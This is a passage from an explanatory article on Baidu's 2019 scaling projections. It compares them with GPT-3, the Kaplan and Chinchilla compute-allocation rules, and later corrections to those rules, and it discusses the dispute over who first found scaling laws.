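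Nobody trains that model, because transformers replaced recurrent networks in language within a few years of the paper. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a sequence at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches for every word in the batch. The paper's formula for one matrix multiplication gives b·h / (2h + 4b) FLOPs per byte for a layer of width h, where b is the number of words multiplied together. With h = 10,000 and 128 sequences of 80 words, a recurrent layer multiplies one word from each sequence at a time and performs about 62 FLOPs per byte. A transformer layer can multiply all the words together and performs about 1,700. That change removed much of the case for designing chips around recurrent networks.

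The extra memory on recent chips is largely for running finished models for users rather than for training. A transformer generates text one token at a time and keeps intermediate results for all the tokens so far in a store called the KV cache. NVIDIA justifies Rubin's capacity by the need to hold large models and larger KV caches. Google's chip for serving models, the TPU 8i, has 288 GB of main memory and 384 MB on the chip, three times the on-chip memory of its training counterpart. Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*, writes that Google sized that on-chip memory for the KV cache of reasoning models. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Google's presenters said that serving needs more memory per unit of computation than training. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos's argument was entirely about training.

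### The projected runs beside real ones

Total computation for one pass through the data is about 6 × parameters × words (or characters, or tokens), which makes it easy to compare the projections with later training runs. The word model would need 6 × 23.8 billion × 77 billion, or 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs, and the character model would need 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer, exceeded the computation projected for the word model. It had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs, 29 times the word model's total and about a tenth of the character model's. OpenAI trained it on V100s, the chip that the paper had used as its template. One V100 would have needed about 800 years at the paper's assumed speed. The projected character model was slightly smaller than GPT-3, at 146 billion parameters. It needs much more computation partly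 because it does a full round of arithmetic for every character, while GPT-3 does one for every token, which covers about four characters of English.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, counted 11 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs in 2020 and 81 by 2024. The largest training run in its more recent summary is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly 170 times the computation for the character model and 45,000 times that for the word model. According to the summary, training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

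Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, so developers of the largest models have let training run much longer than a week. The paper's times are for a single epoch, or one pass through the data. Researchers often trained the networks it studied for several epochs, whereas developers of the largest models usually make little more than one pass through most of their data.

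## How the paper relates to later scaling laws

In January 2020, four months after Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos put their paper online, OpenAI released *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, the study that most people now associate with the term "scaling laws". In it, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how a transformer's loss depends on its size, the amount of training data and the computation used to train it. They cited both Baidu papers as "perhaps the closest to ours in the literature", but noted that they had found data could grow more slowly than the model, whereas the 2017 study had found it must grow faster.

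Part of this disagreement arose because the two groups measured different things. Baidu's curve gives the model size that best fits a data set. With the 2019 exponent for words, parameters grow as the data to the power 0.68, so data grows as the parameter count to the power 1.47 (1/0.68). Kaplan and colleagues stopped training once the loss on unseen text stopped falling. They expected larger models trained this way always to do better, which would mean that a data set has no best model size. They measured how much data a larger model needs to avoid overfitting, or learning quirks of the training text that don't carry over to new text. The penalty from overfitting depended on N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a model eight times larger needed only about five times as much data.

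Their transformers had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. One formula fitted the results:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

L is the loss, N_c and D_c are constants, α_N is about 0.076 and α_D is about 0.1. When model size is unlimited, the formula reduces to (D_c/D)^α_D, which has the same form as Baidu's learning curve. Baidu had measured error and model size as two separate functions of the amount of data. The joint formula also covers models that are too small for their data. Kaplan and colleagues noted that another group had just fitted a similar formula.

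Kaplan and colleagues also reversed the calculation by starting from a fixed amount of computation rather than a target accuracy. They asked which model size and how much data would give the lowest loss, and found it best to train a very large model and stop early, with the loss still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Reaching a given loss this way takes 2.7 times as many parameters as training a smaller model to within 2% of its eventual level, but 65% less computation.

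Weng (2026) writes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that the subject is "at its core" about how to divide computation between model size and data, a question the Baidu group never asked.

### Growing the model or growing the data

An allocation rule nevertheless follows from Baidu's two curves, although the group did not derive one. The computation C for one pass through the data is proportional to parameters times data. For the word model, with p parameters and m words:

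C ∝ p · m and p ∝ m^0.68, so C ∝ m^1.68

m ∝ C^(1/1.68) = C^0.60

p ∝ C^(0.68/1.68) = C^0.40

With ten times the computation, one would use about 2.5 times as many parameters and 4 times as much data. Kaplan and colleagues found that parameters should grow as the 0.73 power of computation, which would mean about 5 times as many parameters and only twice as much data.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reached a third answer. They trained more than 400 models, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), and concluded that parameters and data should grow equally fast, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It outperformed their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and used the same amount of computation.

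The table applies the three rules to the computation for the 2019 word target and to a thousand times that amount. Its values are calculated from the published exponents. OpenAI's training text had 1.4 tokens per word, so Baidu's 77 billion words are equivalent to 108 billion tokens, and one pass over them takes 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Rule | Parameters | Data | At 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs | At 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
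|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu word model, 2019 | C^0.40 | C^0.60 | 24 billion parameters, 108 billion tokens | 390 billion parameters, 6.6 trillion tokens |
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 34 billion parameters, 74 billion tokens | 5.3 trillion parameters, 480 billion tokens |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | C^0.5 | C^0.5 | 11 billion parameters, 230 billion tokens | 360 billion parameters, 7.2 trillion tokens |

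The 2019 paper's target has about 3 words of training data per parameter, or 4.5 tokens. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. The paper's ratio rises with scale because data grows faster than parameters, and it would reach Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter after another hundredfold increase in data.

At the larger budget, Baidu's rule and Chinchilla's almost agree, but partly by luck. Baidu's rule gives the model size that best fits a given data set, however much compute training takes, and a smaller model with more data might reach the same loss with less compute. The exponent also comes from recurrent networks trained on far less text. With the paper's other values of β_p, parameters would grow as C^0.35 (speech) to C^0.47 (characters).

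Under Baidu's assumptions, the exponent for parameters is β_p/(1 + β_p), which can't exceed 0.5 because Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos took 1 as the upper limit for β_p. Chinchilla's rule has an exponent of exactly 0.5. OpenAI's is far higher, and at the larger budget it would give the model 11 parameters for every token of text. That doesn't prove the rule wrong, since Kaplan and colleagues were minimising loss for a given amount of computation. But later experiments showed that the high exponent came mostly from how they had counted and trained their small models.

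### Why OpenAI and DeepMind disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. OpenAI had not matched the schedule for lowering this rate to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this and other explanations in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using more than 900 training runs. They imitated OpenAI's set-up, then corrected one thing at a time.

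| Set-up | Parameters grow as |
|---|---|
| Imitation of OpenAI's experiments | C^0.835 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | C^0.706 |
| Correcting the warm-up | C^0.602 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | C^0.571 |
| Tuning the optimizer at each model size | C^0.497 |

(OpenAI's own exponent was 0.88 before an adjustment for batch size brought it down to 0.73.)

OpenAI left the last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, out of both the parameter count and the estimate of computation. This hardly matters in a large model. A transformer with 48 layers of width 1,600 has about 1.5 billion parameters by OpenAI's count, and its last layer would add 5%. But one of the smallest models OpenAI trained, with 2 layers of width 128, has about 390,000 by the same count, and its last layer would add 6.4 million. Leaving out that layer made the small models look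 much smaller than they were, so the best model size seemed to grow faster with computation than it did.

Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero. OpenAI generally used 3,000 steps of about half a million tokens each, or 1.6 billion tokens in all. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should finish training after 200 million tokens, long before the warm-up ends. At small budgets, getting through the warm-up required training an even smaller model for longer, which again made the slope too steep.

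DeepMind's own explanation mattered least. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, and according to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), Porian and colleagues could reproduce the Chinchilla rule even with a constant learning rate.

The same article discusses Diogo Almeida's July 2026 post *Scaling Laws, Honestly*, which brought the word "bug" into the public discussion. Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, admitted missing the problem too and asked for a corrective note on the 2020 paper. "Bug" is a fair word for leaving out the last layer, but it fits the warm-up and the tuning less well because those were choices of experimental practice. Baidu's 2017 group had run into a similar problem when its word models drifted above the power law until the researchers tuned them more carefully.

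Kaplan and colleagues had themselves noticed a sign that their scaling laws would eventually fail. To avoid overfitting, their models needed data to grow as C^0.54, but under their rule for spending computation, data grew with an exponent only about half as large. They calculated that the two would conflict at around 10²⁴ FLOPs, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3, and concluded that their laws must break down by then. They also wondered whether this was the point where a model had learned everything reliable that can be learned from text, at a loss of about 1.7 nats per token. That is 2.4 nats per word, close to the 2.48 that Baidu had taken from Shannon's work. The Chinchilla rule avoids the conflict because both parameters and data grow as C^0.5, and at that rate of parameter growth OpenAI's overfitting formula requires data to grow only as C^0.37.

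Chinchilla's analysis also needed a correction. The DeepMind group had estimated its rule in three ways: varying the data for models of fixed size, varying model size at fixed computation, and fitting one formula to all the runs. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found a numerical error in the third method. The Chinchilla group acknowledged the error, and the corrected fit agreed with the other two methods.

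Developers then moved away from the Chinchilla ratio on purpose. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter. Training this way takes more computation than following the Chinchilla ratio to reach the same loss, but a smaller model needs less computation each time someone uses it, and for a popular model those savings exceed the extra computation spent on training. Kaplan and colleagues had already mentioned this reason for training smaller models, and estimated that a model 0.6 times the best size needs only about 20% more computation to train.

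### Making the most of a fixed data set

Baidu's question about which model best fits a given data set is closer to a different line of research, on what to do when data runs short. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the usual scaling laws on plentiful data and a single pass through it. The standard formula comes from the Chinchilla study:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

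E is the irreducible error, which Baidu's formula left out, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. For any fixed amount of data D, a larger N always lowers the predicted loss, so the formula has no counterpart to β_p. That is reasonable for a model that sees each piece of text once, but over several epochs a model that is too large can start to memorise its examples.

The best model size for a given data set also depends on the training method. Baidu had already found that changing the optimizer made the best character models about ten times larger. Weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training, also has an effect. When text is scarce, the best setting can be ten or more times stronger than usual, and larger models then keep improving where they would otherwise overfit. A fitted β_p therefore depends on the training method as well as the task, and better control of overfitting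 would change the 2019 model sizes even if the learning curves stayed the same.

### Whether architecture changes the slope

The 2019 projections also relied on the 2017 finding that better architectures lower the learning curve without changing its slope. OpenAI's results for transformers broadly agree. With the number of parameters held constant, varying the depth and width over a wide range changed the loss by only a few percent. The loss of a transformer with 6 very wide layers was within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

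Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained LSTMs on the same text as their transformers, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context just as well as the transformers, but did worse on later tokens. Baidu's word models seem to have read only about 80 words at a time, so a transformer's main advantage might not have shown even if the Baidu group had included one. The OpenAI comparison varied model size but not data, so it doesn't measure the data exponent directly.

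Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested Baidu's rule more closely in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared LSTMs and transformers across a range of compute and found that the transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent. Many other innovations barely changed the exponent. The rule therefore seems to hold for many improvements, but not for the change of architecture that mattered most to language models.

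The advantage of such an innovation grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A new design is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOPs and four times as efficient at 10²⁵, so an experiment at the smaller scale would make it look barely worth adopting. Baidu measured its curves over two or three orders of magnitude of data, and a difference in slope that is hard to see over that range can lead to a large gap when the curves are extrapolated.

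OpenAI's data exponent was −0.095 and Baidu's was −0.066. With OpenAI's exponent, the 26% cut in loss that Baidu wanted for word models would take 25 times as much data, rather than 104 times as much. The difference in exponents can't be attributed to the transformer alone, because the two groups also used different text and split it into different units, and in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory the exponent depends on the text, with different values for children's stories and for Wikipedia.

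Neil Thompson and colleagues got around the problem in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) by projecting from the history of the field, which includes the new architectures that Baidu deliberately left out. They collected published benchmark results, estimated how much computation had gone into each, and extrapolated the relationship to better scores. However, researchers with more computation usually also have newer methods, so the slope mixes the two effects, which Baidu's controlled curves keep separate.

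### The dispute over credit

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper, said in a November 2024 podcast that the pattern was already noticeable in late 2014, when he worked on speech recognition at Baidu with Andrew Ng. *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?* describes the debate that followed over whether Baidu or OpenAI found the pattern first.

Amodei's recollection is good evidence that someone at Baidu noticed the pattern early, but it isn't a published measurement. Baidu's 2017 study reported power laws for both data and model size in four fields, two years before OpenAI's study. OpenAI added the joint formula, the trend with computation and a rule for dividing a budget. The rule was wrong in its details, but the question of how to divide a budget guided most of the later work. Baidu has the better claim to scaling laws in the sense of predictable power laws in deep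 learning, while OpenAI has the better claim to them as a method for deciding how large a model to train.

Amari and others had derived curves in the early 1990s in which error falls as a power of the amount of data, and Kaplan and colleagues cited Banko and Brill's 2001 experiments, so neither company discovered this relationship. The 2019 Baidu paper lists an address in Sunnyvale, California, so the dispute does not fit a contest between China and the United States very well.

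Most of Baidu's recognition goes to the 2017 study. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* credits it, along with Kaplan and colleagues, with laying the foundation of the field. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) cites it alongside the OpenAI and DeepMind papers for the basic finding.

The influence of *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* is harder to trace. Kaplan and colleagues cited the paper, but the only Baidu result they discussed, on how fast data must grow, was from 2017. They derived the factor of 6 FLOPs per parameter by counting the operations in a transformer, and did not cite Baidu for it.
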